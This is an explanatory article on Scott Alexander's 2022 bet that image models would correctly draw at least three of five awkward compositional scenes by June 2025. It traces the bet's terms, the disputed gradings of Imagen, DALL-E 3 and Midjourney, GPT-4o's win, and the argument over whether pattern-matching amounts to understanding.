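# Scott Alexander's "Now I Really Won That AI Bet" (2025) and the image-model bet it settled

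## The 2022 bet and its terms

In June 2022 the American blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that three years later an AI model would be able to draw at least three of five awkwardly specified scenes. He won when OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five on 1 June 2025, and the bet's judge agreed. Alexander announced the result that July in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

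Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, covers medicine, forecasting, AI and other subjects. His opponent, Vitor, was one of the blog's commenters. They disagreed about text-to-image models, AI systems that produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. More broadly, they disagreed about whether such systems' mistakes would disappear as developers built bigger and better-trained versions, or came from something missing that more size and training could not supply. The result did not settle this question for everyone. Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, denied that it showed mastery of the underlying skill.

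### DALL-E 2 and compositionality

The argument started over DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image model that had just come out. It could produce beautiful pictures, but it was bad at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description so that each property and relation attaches to the right object. Alexander's example, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, was a request for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. Most of the ingredients turned up in DALL-E 2's pictures, and the sphere was on the cube more often than would happen by chance, but the model could not keep track of how the words related to one another. Four colours can go with four objects in 24 ways, and only one of those is right. A system that picks up the words but not the grammar has little basis for choosing among them, except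 which arrangements were common in its training pictures.

A second example came from Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose paid raters later graded images for the bet. Its staff asked DALL-E 2 for a red cat on top of a blue dog, beside a purple lake, with a black pig in the sky. No picture had a blue dog or a flying pig, only one cat was red, and in two pictures the cat sat on the pig.

Alexander had run into the problem when he borrowed a friend's access to DALL-E 2 to design stained-glass window panels of the virtues of rationality, an attempt he described on Astral Codex Ten in late May 2022. Charles Darwin with his finches came fairly easily. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, who kept a pet moose, came out looking a little like Santa Claus, and when Alexander changed the moose to a reindeer, Brahe acquired a red and white cap. For the virtue of scholarship, Alexander wanted Alexandra Elbakyan,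 the founder of the pirate research library Sci-Hub, in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 dropped the stained-glass style and put a window in the library instead. None of the images in that first batch had the key in the raven's mouth. Alexander thought that every object in a prompt pulls the whole scene towards the sort of picture in which that object usually appears.

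### What each side expected

He ended the post by guessing that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" the problems, and that letting the model look at other pictures for style would solve the rest. He thought some larger model might have fixed them already. If not, he expected a few months of research to do it.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Vitor asked Alexander why he was so confident. Vitor thought the central problem was that DALL-E had no internal world model, meaning no representation of things and their relations that it could check a sentence's meaning against. He thought language models had the same defect and did well only when the request was vague and left plenty of room for interpretation, as with poetry or a fanciful story. He also brought up Alexander's 2020 forecast that models with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network)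 would exist by about 2022. Alexander replied that he had called that forecast irresponsible when he made it, and that models had reached 10 trillion. Commenters then disputed even the 10 trillion figure, arguing that those networks were not dense ones like GPT.

Vitor wrote, "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," and offered to bet. A problem is AI-complete if a machine able to solve it could also do more or less any intellectual task a person can. On that view, reliable composition would require human-level AI.

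In the Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet*, Alexander based his reasoning on how newer language models had handled prompts that older ones failed. In January 2020 Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the dominant approach to AI, had published a list of easy prompts that OpenAI's text model GPT-2 got wrong. For example, GPT-2 gave the total as five when told that two trophies were on a table and another was added. Alexander ran nine of these prompts through the newest version of GPT-3 and judged that it got between five and seven right. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had patched the published ones. He took six prompts from a later list of failures by the original GPT-3, and by his count the newer version scored four and a half. He saw no reason why DALL-E's mistakes should be different if bigger models of the same kind kept overcoming such failures within a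 year or two.

Alexander generalized from very few cases, which he graded himself, and he was open about how little evidence he had. The cases are evidence against treating a current failure as a permanent limit. They are much weaker evidence about what a model lacks, and Alexander conceded this in advance when he wrote that a programmer could fix every complaint about ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, and still not have made anything intelligent.

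A few days later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he narrowed the forecast to the claim that "certain particular minor problems with DALL-E" would go away with the next update. He was far less sure about the deeper question. He suspected, at close to 50-50, that people have no separate faculty for modelling the world, and that pattern-matching gradually becomes something that can be called world-modelling as a brain or a network grows. He gave only a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive without another paradigm shift. The bet covered the claim he was confident about, so winning it would do little to settle the deeper question.

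### The five prompts

Alexander first offered to bet Vitor $100 that AI could produce a single picture, the woman in the library with the raven, before 2025. He chose the deadline as a compromise between his own estimate of a few months and Vitor's expectation that it would have to wait for general intelligence, which would probably take longer. Vitor considered whether one picture was an adequate test, then asked for three successes out of five. He wanted prompts of similar complexity, from different domains, that combined concepts in different ways, such as two interacting objects with two properties each. Alexander then wrote the following five prompts, each naming a style and a scene.

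| Short name | Style | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | Stained glass | a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth |
| Cat | Oil painting | a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat |
| Llama | Digital art | a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert |
| Fox | 3D render | an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick |
| Farmer | Pixel art | a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball |

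Each prompt resembles a more ordinary picture that a model could produce instead of the one Alexander wanted. In the raven prompt, a model has to put the key in the raven's beak and the raven on the woman's shoulder, and it can get either wrong. The word "library" may also lead a model to draw a room with a stained-glass window instead of a picture made of stained glass. The hat in the cat prompt tends to end up on the man, since painters have put top hats on many men and very few cats. Bells on animals normally hang at the neck, so the tail is the difficult part of the llama prompt. Lipstick is normally worn by people, so it ends up on the astronaut. The farmer prompt is difficult because farmers are seldom inside cathedrals and basketballs are usually orange. One reader, commenting on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, compared the red basketball to a wineglass filled to the brim, another request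 where models have trouble departing from the usual image.

Two of the prompts are also ambiguous. "Wearing a top hat" could describe the man, and "wearing lipstick" the astronaut. A commenter asked early on whether such readings would earn credit, and readers on Astral Codex Ten raised the point again that September. Alexander later answered that he had meant the wording to settle it, and that the real obstacle was the generators' tendency to draw plausible scenes. That is a fair description of the difficulty, but a model could still fail the cat prompt by following the likelier of two permissible readings, which slightly favoured Vitor.

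### Terms, stake and starting score

On 1 June 2025 the two would give the five prompts to the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander. Either of them could run the test, or they could find someone with access to do it. The model would produce ten images per prompt, the number DALL-E 2 returned at the time. A prompt counted as passed if at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Alexander needed three passes out of five, all from the same model.

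The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would report the result on his blog either way. If he and Vitor disagreed, Gwern Branwen would judge, with someone called Cassander as reserve. Gwern is a pseudonymous essayist known for arguing that AI improves predictably as developers add data and computing power. Gwern had also complained about people who judged the field by its old, cheap systems. The judge was therefore not a sceptic, but the strict wording of the bet was Vitor's main protection. If nobody could get access to the leading model, Alexander and Vitor would look at its makers' public demonstrations, and the loser would pay only if they both agreed that one of them was obviously right.

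The final terms set a single test on one date, so Alexander could not win early. Under his first offer, a success at any time before 2025 would have been enough. A model that passed in 2022 would have made a pass in 2025 very likely, but the $100 would not yet have been due. Alexander overlooked this when he claimed victory with Google's Imagen in September 2022. The terms also don't cover changing the wording of a prompt to suit a particular model.

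Surge's 2022 article gives the stake as $3,000, which is almost certainly a mistake. The stake is $100 both in the original comment thread and in Alexander's 2025 post, which ends with him asking Vitor for the money. *My Bet* mentions no sum. The September 2022 post, to which Surge was responding, quotes the terms but leaves out the sentence about payment that comes next. That omission explains how Surge could have got the amount wrong, but not where $3,000 came from. The figure doesn't seem to come from another wager of the period either. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus went through the bets then on offer, including one of $100,000 to Elon Musk, and none was for $3,000.

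Alexander gave DALL-E 2 a starting score of 0/5. He graded strictly and failed it on the farmer prompt because the farmer stood in front of the cathedral, not in it. Surge AI also judged that it failed all five prompts. The fox pictures mostly included the astronaut, the fox and the lipstick, but the astronaut was wearing the lipstick, and one panel merged the fox and the astronaut into a single creature.

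### How demanding the rule was

The scoring rule is strict about each image and lenient about the set. A little arithmetic shows how far the leniency goes. Suppose a model gets any one image entirely right with probability p, the same for every prompt, and that each attempt is independent of the others. All ten attempts at a prompt fail with probability (1 − p)^10, so the prompt passes with probability

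q = 1 − (1 − p)^10

and Alexander wins if three, four or five prompts pass, which has probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

| Chance that one image is right (p) | Chance that a prompt passes (q) | Chance that Alexander wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The bet is even when p, the chance that a single image is correct, is about 6.7%. With one image per prompt instead of ten, p would have to be 50%. A commenter in 2025 made a similar point without the formula, noting that three correct pictures out of fifty (6%) could be enough if they were for three different prompts.

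Getting even one image in ten entirely right is still harder than it sounds, because a single image has to meet every requirement in the prompt. If we count four requirements in the raven prompt (the style, the library, the bird on the shoulder and the key in the beak), a model that meets each one 60% of the time, independently, meets all four in only about 13% of its images. It then has a 75% chance of passing in ten attempts.

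These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. The prompts differed in difficulty, and a model that always drew two of the five scenes correctly and never got the other three right would succeed in 40% of its images and still lose. Attempts at the same prompt also aren't independent. A model that tends to put the lipstick on the astronaut will do so in most of the ten pictures, so the extra attempts help less than the formula implies.

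## Early tests and the withdrawn claim of victory, 2022 to 2024

Google had two image models newer than DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti, and restricted access to both. In the summer of 2022, Alexander used Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 237* to ask for a reader who could run the five prompts on one of them. A Google employee got permission and ran them. In September, three months into the three-year bet, Alexander announced on Astral Codex Ten that he had won.

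By Alexander's count, Imagen passed the cat, llama and farmer prompts, scoring 3/5. Parti scored 2/5. It also drew a third scene correctly, but only in its eleventh image, one more than the rule allowed. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had announced in August, scored 0/5. Alexander forgot to test Midjourney, another new model.

Google had announced Imagen in May, a month before the bet, so Alexander thought a winning model had probably existed before he and Vitor agreed on terms. He called the result "some evidence" that scaling and normal progress were enough to improve compositionality, though he didn't claim that Imagen had mastered it. He said he would be surprised if image models got no better from there.

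Google had sent ten images for each prompt, and Alexander published four, making sure that the best of the ten was among them. Marcus accused Google of having "snookered" Alexander, who replied in *Open Thread 242* that Google had run the prompts exactly as he asked, that the six unpublished images didn't change much, and that any fault was his own. But he accepted that Marcus had made sensible points about how sure anyone should be after five examples.

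### Robots in place of people

Google's safety rules stopped Imagen from drawing people, so Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Imagen had to draw a robot looking at a cat, a robot child on a llama and a robot farmer with a basketball. Even these prompts set off a surprising number of safety warnings.

The swap changed how difficult the prompts were. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that in pictures, robots wear top hats far less often than men do, so a model that simply drew the likelier picture might now put the hat on the cat. By contrast, the swap probably made the farmer prompt harder, because few pictures show robots as farmers. Alexander conceded that the best image was only "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", with a little hat, but passed it because he thought Imagen would have drawn a human farmer just as well as it drew robots. He thus gave Imagen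 credit for a picture it had not produced, but made no matching deduction for the cat prompt.

Alexander and Vitor also gave conflicting accounts of whether they had agreed to the change. In his 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that "we agreed that robots could stand in for humans". In his 2022 announcement, he had called the robots a demand that was "not-in-the-original-bet". After the bet ended, Vitor complained that Alexander had changed the terms to suit the models' limitations without consulting him. Alexander conceded the point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, which suggests they had not agreed. Alexander most likely made the change with the people helping him at Google and later misremembered Vitor as taking part.

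### Surge's evaluation

Many readers thought Alexander had graded Imagen too generously. Several could find no bell on the llama's tail, only a small shape near its rump. One noticed that the llama had turned partly into a robot, though the prompt made only the child a robot. This was the kind of error the bet was about. The same reader would have passed the farmer, given the trouble over human figures, but failed the llama. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, then asked the company's paid raters to judge the images.

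Surge AI first showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the sample of guesses it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. One person thought the bell was around the llama's neck, and another thought it was hanging from the snout. Raters saw the raven on the robot's head instead of its shoulder, and took what was supposed to be the key for a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut. Nobody described the robot with the basketball as a farmer or mentioned a cathedral.

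Having people guess the prompt from the picture is a useful check because people who already know the prompt tend to find what it describes. It is also stricter than the terms of the bet, since people leave things out when they describe a picture. For example, nobody guessed that the cat picture was set in a factory, and guessers placed the robot and the cat on a stage or a countertop instead. The cat prompt still did well once the raters knew what the picture was meant to show.

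In the main evaluation, ten raters saw each image with its prompt and judged whether the image was accurate. Nine accepted the best cat image. The tenth thought it looked neither like an oil painting nor much like a factory. Two other cat images got seven votes each.

The raters split five to five on the best llama image. Some of those who rejected it thought the object at the llama's rear was a globe, not a bell. Others weren't sure whether the object was attached to the llama or held by the robot, and some thought the robot looked more like a teenager than a child. The raven and fox prompts failed, as they had in Alexander's own grading.

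The images for the farmer prompt met almost none of its requirements. None of the raters thought any of the robots looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge had also asked raters to draw what a robot farmer in a cathedral might look like.

Surge concluded that only the cat prompt had clearly passed and that the llama was arguable, so the bet should stay open. Alexander later recorded the verdict as 1/5. Even with the llama, he would have had only two passes and still needed the farmer, a prompt he had passed by making an allowance. In June he had failed DALL-E 2 on the same prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral, and Imagen's robot should have failed by that standard too.

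Surge then compared Imagen with DALL-E 2. Twenty raters saw both models' pictures for each prompt, without knowing which model made which, and rated their relative accuracy on a five-point scale. They preferred Imagen for the raven and the llama, and slightly preferred it for the cat, though that result depended on who was supposed to be wearing the hat. They preferred DALL-E 2 for the fox and slightly preferred it for the farmer.

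These results count against Alexander's claim. He had credited Imagen with at least understanding that the lipstick belonged on the fox, but Surge's raters saw lipstick on some of DALL-E 2's foxes and on none of Imagen's. Alexander had counted the farmer scene as his third pass, but the raters thought the older DALL-E 2 had drawn it slightly better.

The comparison is weaker evidence about compositionality than about accuracy in general, because several raters chose DALL-E 2 for its more convincing pixel art or 3D rendering. Raters also disagreed about what the pictures contained. One preferred Imagen's farmer images because they thought one showed a red basketball inside a cathedral, but the raters in the accuracy vote had found no cathedral interior.

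### The retraction

The bet's terms made Gwern the judge of any disagreement, but Alexander deferred to Surge's survey. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245*, he wrote that most of the people Chen had surveyed thought one or two of the prompts had succeeded, not three. He withdrew his claim to have won, said the bet was presumably still on, and added, "Sorry to Vitor and others." Vitor could easily have missed this brief apology, which appeared in the second of seven items in a weekly notice.

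Alexander withdrew the claim in an entry dated about 8 October 2022 in *Mistakes*, Astral Codex Ten's public list of his errors. In it, he attributes the error to his own interpretation of whether the images matched the prompts.

### DALL-E 3, Midjourney and the 2023 forecasts

Chen had now become the bet's unofficial referee. Alexander's annual prediction contest included a question on whether any AI would win the bet by the end of 2023. The forecasting site Metaculus ran it as *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) and added the condition that the result satisfy Chen. Forecasters therefore had to predict how strictly Chen would grade as well as how good the models would be.

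Forecasters thought Alexander was more likely than not to win. Metaculus shows a forecast of 90% from 85 people on a question that opened on 22 December 2022 and closed on 31 December 2023, so the 90% is probably the final figure. Alexander's 2025 post gives 62%, without a date or the name of a site. That figure could be an earlier Metaculus forecast, or it could come from Manifold, a prediction market that also had a question on the bet.

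Surge tested DALL-E 3 (OpenAI's successor to DALL-E 2) and a newer version of Midjourney. It generated ten images per prompt with each model, and five raters judged every image. DALL-E 3 could draw people, so the prompts no longer had to replace them with robots. On 8 January 2024, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) scored DALL-E 3 at 2/5 and Midjourney at 0/5.

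None of Midjourney's 50 images was right. The llamas had no bells, the ravens had no keys, several of the cat pictures merged the man and the cat into one creature, and one of the farmer pictures had a basketball in place of the sun.

DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two. It got none of the raven, llama or fox images right. The bell was never near the llama's tail, and the key was never in the raven's mouth. In all, 11 of its 50 images were correct, or 22%, but it lost the bet because nine of those were of the cat. If the prompts had been equally difficult and the images independent, a model with that success rate would have won more than 99% of the time.

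The fox prompt came closest to giving Alexander his third pass, but no DALL-E 3 image met both of the difficult requirements, that the fox wear lipstick and that the astronaut hold it. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut was holding the fox, but the red shape at its mouth wasn't clearly lipstick.

Chen expected people to dispute these two pictures, so he asked raters who write detailed prompts for training image models to describe them without seeing the original prompt. They described the first fox as floating near the astronaut. In the second, one saw a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth and another saw its tongue. Their descriptions support Chen's decision, but this test was stricter than the one used in 2022, when the cat picture passed even though people guessing without the prompt had missed the factory. Chen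 doesn't mention a similar check on the two farmer pictures he passed, and he admitted that their red basketballs could have been redder. The score would have been 3/5 if he had judged the fox more leniently, or 1/5 if he had judged the basketball more strictly.

Chen also wrote, more firmly than before, that none of Imagen's llamas had a bell on its tail, though in 2022 his raters had split evenly over the best one.

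Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311* that, according to Chen, the image generators were "not quite there". Some forecasters were furious when the question resolved as no. Alexander quotes one who asked, "Are you kidding me?", and another who called Chen an asshole. The terms required a scene "correct in every particular", and the Metaculus question named Chen as the person to satisfy, though the forecasters' anger is understandable if they thought they were predicting whether the pictures would look broadly right. Chen still expected a model to win by 2025. He doubted how well the bet measured a model's understanding of images, since DALL-E 3 was close to winning and still couldn't put a bell on a tail.

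### Imagen 3

Late in 2024, two people claimed that a Google model had passed. The first, a Discord user called askwho, said it had happened in September, but hadn't published the images and couldn't remember all the details. Askwho said the model was Imagen 2, though Alexander thought it might have been Imagen 3, given the timing.

The second claim, in December, included images. A tester had run the prompts on Imagen 3 and scored it 4/5, with only the raven prompt failing. The tester used the four images Imagen 3 produced at a time instead of ten, and Google's filters blocked at least one of the four for the cat and farmer prompts. Using fewer images could only lower the score, because six more might have included a correct raven but could not have turned a pass into a failure.

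Alexander gave the same pictures 3/5. He agreed that the cat and the farmer passed, and accepted that the bell was finally on the llama's tail. He also agreed that the raven failed, because the picture wasn't stained glass. He disagreed about the fox, which he thought still had no lipstick.

By Alexander's count, Imagen 3 had the three passes needed to win, but he was now more cautious than in 2022. He tried to get a ruling from Chen, heard nothing back, and decided to let the bet run its full length. If Surge's raters had been stricter and rejected one of the three images because a basketball was too orange or a bell was slightly out of place, Imagen 3 would have scored 2/5, the same as DALL-E 3.

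Imagen and Imagen 3 each appear twice in the table because two graders scored their pictures. In 2022, the graders disagreed about whether Alexander had enough passes to win. By December 2024, both of Imagen 3's graders had given him enough, though Surge, the strictest grader so far, had not scored that model's pictures.

| Date | Model | Images per prompt | Grader | Prompts passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
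| September 2022 | Imagen | 10 | Alexander | Cat, llama, farmer | 3/5 |
| Autumn 2022 | Imagen | Apparently the 4 published | Surge, 10 raters | Cat (llama split 5 to 5) | 1/5 |
| September 2022 | Parti | 10, plus an eleventh that did not count | Alexander | Two, not named | 2/5 |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Not stated | Alexander | None | 0/5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 10 | Surge, 5 raters | Cat, farmer | 2/5 |
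| January 2024 | Midjourney | 10 | Surge, 5 raters | None | 0/5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Up to 4 | The tester | Cat, llama, fox, farmer | 4/5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | The same images | Alexander | Cat, llama, farmer | 3/5 |

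## The June 2025 test and its acceptance

On 1 June 2025, the date fixed in the terms, a reader gave the five prompts to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Alexander published one picture per prompt on Astral Codex Ten that July and scored them 5/5. He wrote that every picture was right on the first try, so the reader didn't need the other nine attempts the terms allowed for each prompt.

Alexander wrongly dated the model's release to May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the company began releasing the feature on 25 March 2025 as ChatGPT's default image generator. Alexander may have been thinking of GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, more than ten months before it made the model's image generation available (Willison's blog post *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). The mistake doesn't affect the bet, which depended only on what a model could do on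 1 June, but the winning model came out 68 days before that deadline, not in the final month.

Five correct pictures in five attempts is far better than Alexander needed. A model with an even chance of winning the bet gets about 6.7% of its images right. If the prompts were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would get all five right about once in 740,000 tests. Even a model that got 55% of its images right would do so only one time in twenty. We have only Alexander's word that these were first tries, but another reader had run the same prompts a few weeks earlier and was struck by how similar the pictures were, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

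The result also changed Alexander's view of the earlier rounds. He now thought the judges had been right to reject the older models, which he described as "sort of blundering about" and getting some prompts right by coincidence.

### The five pictures

The raven picture had to be in stained glass and show a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. DALL-E 3 had always failed on the key. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, readers who found fault with the new picture criticized the stained glass instead. One noticed that many of the lines representing cames, the metal strips that hold the pieces of glass together in a real window, didn't join up, especially around the face, though the lines might pass as paint on the glass. Another called the stained glass "a fail". A third found it only half convincing and thought the old-fashioned window in the scene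 suggested a blurry understanding of the request, but didn't want to dispute the verdict.

This is the most serious objection. The terms required the "scene" to be correct in every particular. Alexander can't easily argue that style isn't part of the scene, because in December 2024 he failed Imagen 3's raven for not being stained glass. He thought GPT-4o was an obvious improvement in matching the styles, but it could still have gotten this one partly wrong.

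For the cat prompt, the model had to produce an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. One reader saw nothing that identified the setting as a factory. Another pointed to the pipes and a wheel on the right. The first reader replied that the bet was supposed to test for more than the right "vibe", that the room looked more like an old boiler room, and that it had too many pipe flanges, in places that made no sense. The criticism is fair, but it is a weak reason to fail the image, because most of Surge's raters had accepted Imagen's cat in 2022 even though its factory was also hard to recognize. The first reader agreed that Alexander had won.

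The llama picture had to be digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail. This prompt had been in dispute since 2022 because of the bell, but the readers who criticized the other pictures did not complain about this one.

The fox picture had to be a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. The reader who had examined the cames also doubted this one, because foxes have snouts and this animal didn't. Someone else defended it as a cartoon fox and said any artist would have to take liberties to make a fox look as if it were wearing lipstick. The defence is persuasive, especially from someone who had failed the stained glass. The objection is to the fox's anatomy, but the prompt was difficult because the model had to put the lipstick on the right character and the fox in the astronaut's arms.

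The farmer picture had to be pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. One reader called the ball "obviously orange" and said that a human artist would have made it red enough that nobody could mistake it for an ordinary one. Another accepted it because ordinary basketballs are reddish-orange. That is too generous, because if an ordinary ball counts as red, the word "red" adds nothing to the prompt.

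### Gwern's ruling

Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet" and said the images looked correct. Gwern also had a better argument for the ball, and was willing to call it red "because of the overall yellow tint". People allow for the lighting when they judge a colour (colour constancy), which is why a white shirt still looks white under a yellow lamp. A yellow cast over a whole picture can shift a red ball towards orange, but a viewer who allows for the cast will still see it as red.

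But an orange ball could look much the same. In an argument about a basketball in a different AI picture, one reader compared the red and green values of the pixels. The ratio of red to green was about 1.5 for the colour of an orange, 2.5 for a fox's fur and 5 for the ball, which made the ball about as red as the fox's lipstick. Nobody seems to have measured the farmer's ball this way.

No panel of raters judged GPT-4o's pictures. Surge AI's raters might have been stricter, since in January 2024 they found most of DALL-E 3's basketballs more orange than red. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* had already raised the concern that Chen might not find Imagen 3's basketball red enough.

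The terms called for Gwern's judgement only if Alexander and Vitor disagreed. Alexander published the ruling without consulting Vitor, so he didn't yet know whether they disagreed.

### Whether the win survives stricter grading

Readers had doubts about four of the five pictures, but Alexander needed only three to win. The reader who objected to the cames thought 4/5 would be a fairer score. A stricter grader might fail the farmer as well as the raven, which would still leave the cat, the llama and the fox. Alexander would lose only if the grader also failed the cat over its factory or the fox over its snout.

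Even that wouldn't have settled the bet in Vitor's favour, because the terms allowed nine more attempts at each prompt. If a grader had rejected the raven, the farmer and the cat, Alexander would have needed one good image from the 27 attempts left for those prompts. His chance of getting one would have been 75% if each attempt had a 5% chance of being right, and 94% if each had a 10% chance. If the grader had rejected the fox too, he would have needed passes on two of the four prompts, and his chances would have been 47% at the lower rate and 83% at the higher.

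These figures treat the attempts as independent, which favors Alexander. A model that draws stained-glass faces badly, or tints its pictures yellow, will probably do so in most attempts. Still, the win is much more secure than the perfect score.

### Vitor's concession and complaint

Vitor replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He began, "I concede the bet", and disputed none of the pictures. One reader argued that Alexander hadn't technically won, because GPT-4o might have trained on discussion of the prompts. Another answered that "a bet is won or lost by its terms", and the terms didn't exclude such a model.

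Vitor also wrote in his comment about how Alexander had treated him. In September 2022, Alexander had announced his victory without asking whether Vitor agreed, and Vitor woke up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as finished. He wrote that he wasn't famous and had no Substack or AI company. He found it hard to push back against that kind of social pressure, so his first response was mild, and he tried to work out whether he was the one seeing things wrongly.

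He had expected that he and Alexander would deal with each other as peers on this one small matter. Over time he came to feel that he had been "just a prop" for producing more blog content, and that Alexander saved the real exchange of ideas for people with companies and thousands of followers. He was fairly sure Alexander hadn't meant to do this, but asked him to be more respectful of the power difference between himself and his readers.

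Vitor said that Alexander apologized to "a bunch of famous people" when he withdrew the claim, but never to Vitor himself. The brief retraction notice did apologize to Vitor by name, but Alexander hadn't consulted him about the retraction either.

Alexander accepted the criticism in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, which appeared after the victory post of 8 July 2025 and no later than 17 July, when a ticket offer it advertised expired. He admitted that he had changed the terms, announced his first victory, retracted it, apologized for it and announced the second one, all without consulting Vitor. He called this bad behaviour and wrote that in his excitement he had lost sight of Vitor as "a real person" with a right to be asked. Vitor had complained only about the 2022 announcement, but Alexander also apologized for the one he had just made.

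Neither Vitor's concession nor *Open Thread 390* mentions a payment, so it isn't clear whether Vitor ever paid the $100.

### How wrong Vitor was

Vitor thought the terms were broadly right but the prompts "a bit too easy". He said he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", and that he would have won if the bet had run for two years.

The recorded tests support Alexander's claim about a two-year bet, which would have ended in June 2024. The best score from an outside grader by then was the 2/5 that Surge AI gave DALL-E 3 in January 2024. Alexander had scored Imagen at 3/5 in 2022, but he withdrew that claim. The first later claim of a pass dates from September 2024, and the first with published pictures from December. The main reservation is that DALL-E 3 would have won if its disputed fox image had been accepted. There is also no recorded test between January and June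 2024, though a model released in those months would have had to beat DALL-E 3's score to win.

Vitor could have made an even stronger point about Alexander's original offer, which was a bet on the raven picture alone, to be drawn before 2025. When Imagen 3 attempted it in December 2024, both the tester and Alexander judged that it had failed. Unless some other model had drawn it by then without anyone reporting it, Vitor would have won that bet, though narrowly, since GPT-4o's image generator came out less than three months after the deadline. He lost the actual bet partly because he had asked for a broader test, which had a later deadline and allowed failures on two of the five prompts.

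"Not by a lot" is a fair description of the timing. One reader went further and thought the result was close to a tie, since the earlier attempts had failed and a winning model arrived so near the deadline. But the images exceeded the bet's terms by a wide margin. As another reader replied, Alexander had needed one good image in ten on three of the five prompts, and he got a good image on the first try for all five.

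But Vitor's main argument in 2022 was that truly solving the problem seemed AI-complete, and by that standard a model that could draw these scenes should have been much more than three years away. He answered that drawing five one-line prompts isn't truly solving the problem, which he thought was still very far away. He also rejected the "stochastic parrot" view that AI merely recombines patterns without understanding them. Alexander had quoted him as an example of that view in the victory post.

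Vitor admitted that he hadn't kept up closely with image models, and his evidence that the problem remained came from a language model. He had recently asked Anthropic's Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude found the right parts of the script and explained each change clearly, but the script it returned was about half as long as the original and didn't run. It had not met the unstated requirement that everything else stay the same. Vitor said similar things had happened to him many times, and he suspected that if developers trained this fault away, the same kind of problem would appear elsewhere.

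His example, from mid-2025, shows a model doing the difficult part of a task and failing at a simpler one, but it's less clear that this is the same problem as putting lipstick on the wrong character. Claude dropped material it should have kept, while the image models usually had the right objects and combined them wrongly. Vitor counted both as failures of compositionality because both tasks require the model to follow several instructions at once, some of which apply only to a small part of the result. This is a broader sense of compositionality than the five prompts tested.

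## What the win does and does not show about AI

Alexander used the result to argue on Astral Codex Ten that no barrier separates matching patterns from understanding. In his view, a system moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and "real understanding" is just the name people give to pattern-matching that has reached human depth. He allowed that people are still much better at a certain form of mental agency, but he thought this was a difference in degree, not in kind.

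Alexander's main evidence was AI's track record. He wrote that whenever people had said AI could never do something without real understanding, it had gone on to do it with better pattern-matching. GPT-2 couldn't add one trophy to two trophies, but by 2025 Alexander could cite the mathematician Terence Tao comparing an AI to a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student.

Alexander had explained in 2022 why he thought people might work the same way. He put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and pointed out that a child isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have. When one part of a brain dies, another can usually take over, which suggested to him that brain regions start out much alike and develop their functions through learning. He also thought the roughly five million years separating humans from chimpanzees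 gave evolution enough time to enlarge the brain but not to produce a fundamentally new kind.

The track record is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a task enters the record only after an AI has done it. A task that no AI can do yet never counts against the thesis, since Alexander can expect a later one to do it. The pictures also don't show how GPT-4o made them. A model that worked out an explicit plan of the scene before drawing could produce the same five images as one that didn't. Marcus made a similar point, citing the psychologist John R. Anderson's argument that different mechanisms can give the same answers. The result is good evidence against the view that such systems could never draw these scenes, but we learn little from it about what understanding is.

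### The longer fox prompt

Alexander also published an image that GPT-4o got wrong. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under his arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about winning the bet. A raven with a key in its mouth was supposed to sit on the fox's shoulder, but GPT-4o placed it almost an arm's length from the fox's neck.

Alexander compared image models' trouble with complicated prompts to a person trying to remember a complicated request after hearing it once. He wrote that AI models could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones, and that people fail at about the same point. He admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison, and that the model, unlike the person, has the prompt in front of it the whole time. He expected the problem to go away when AI could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then draw the rest. Developers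 might add this planning by hand, or it might emerge from training.

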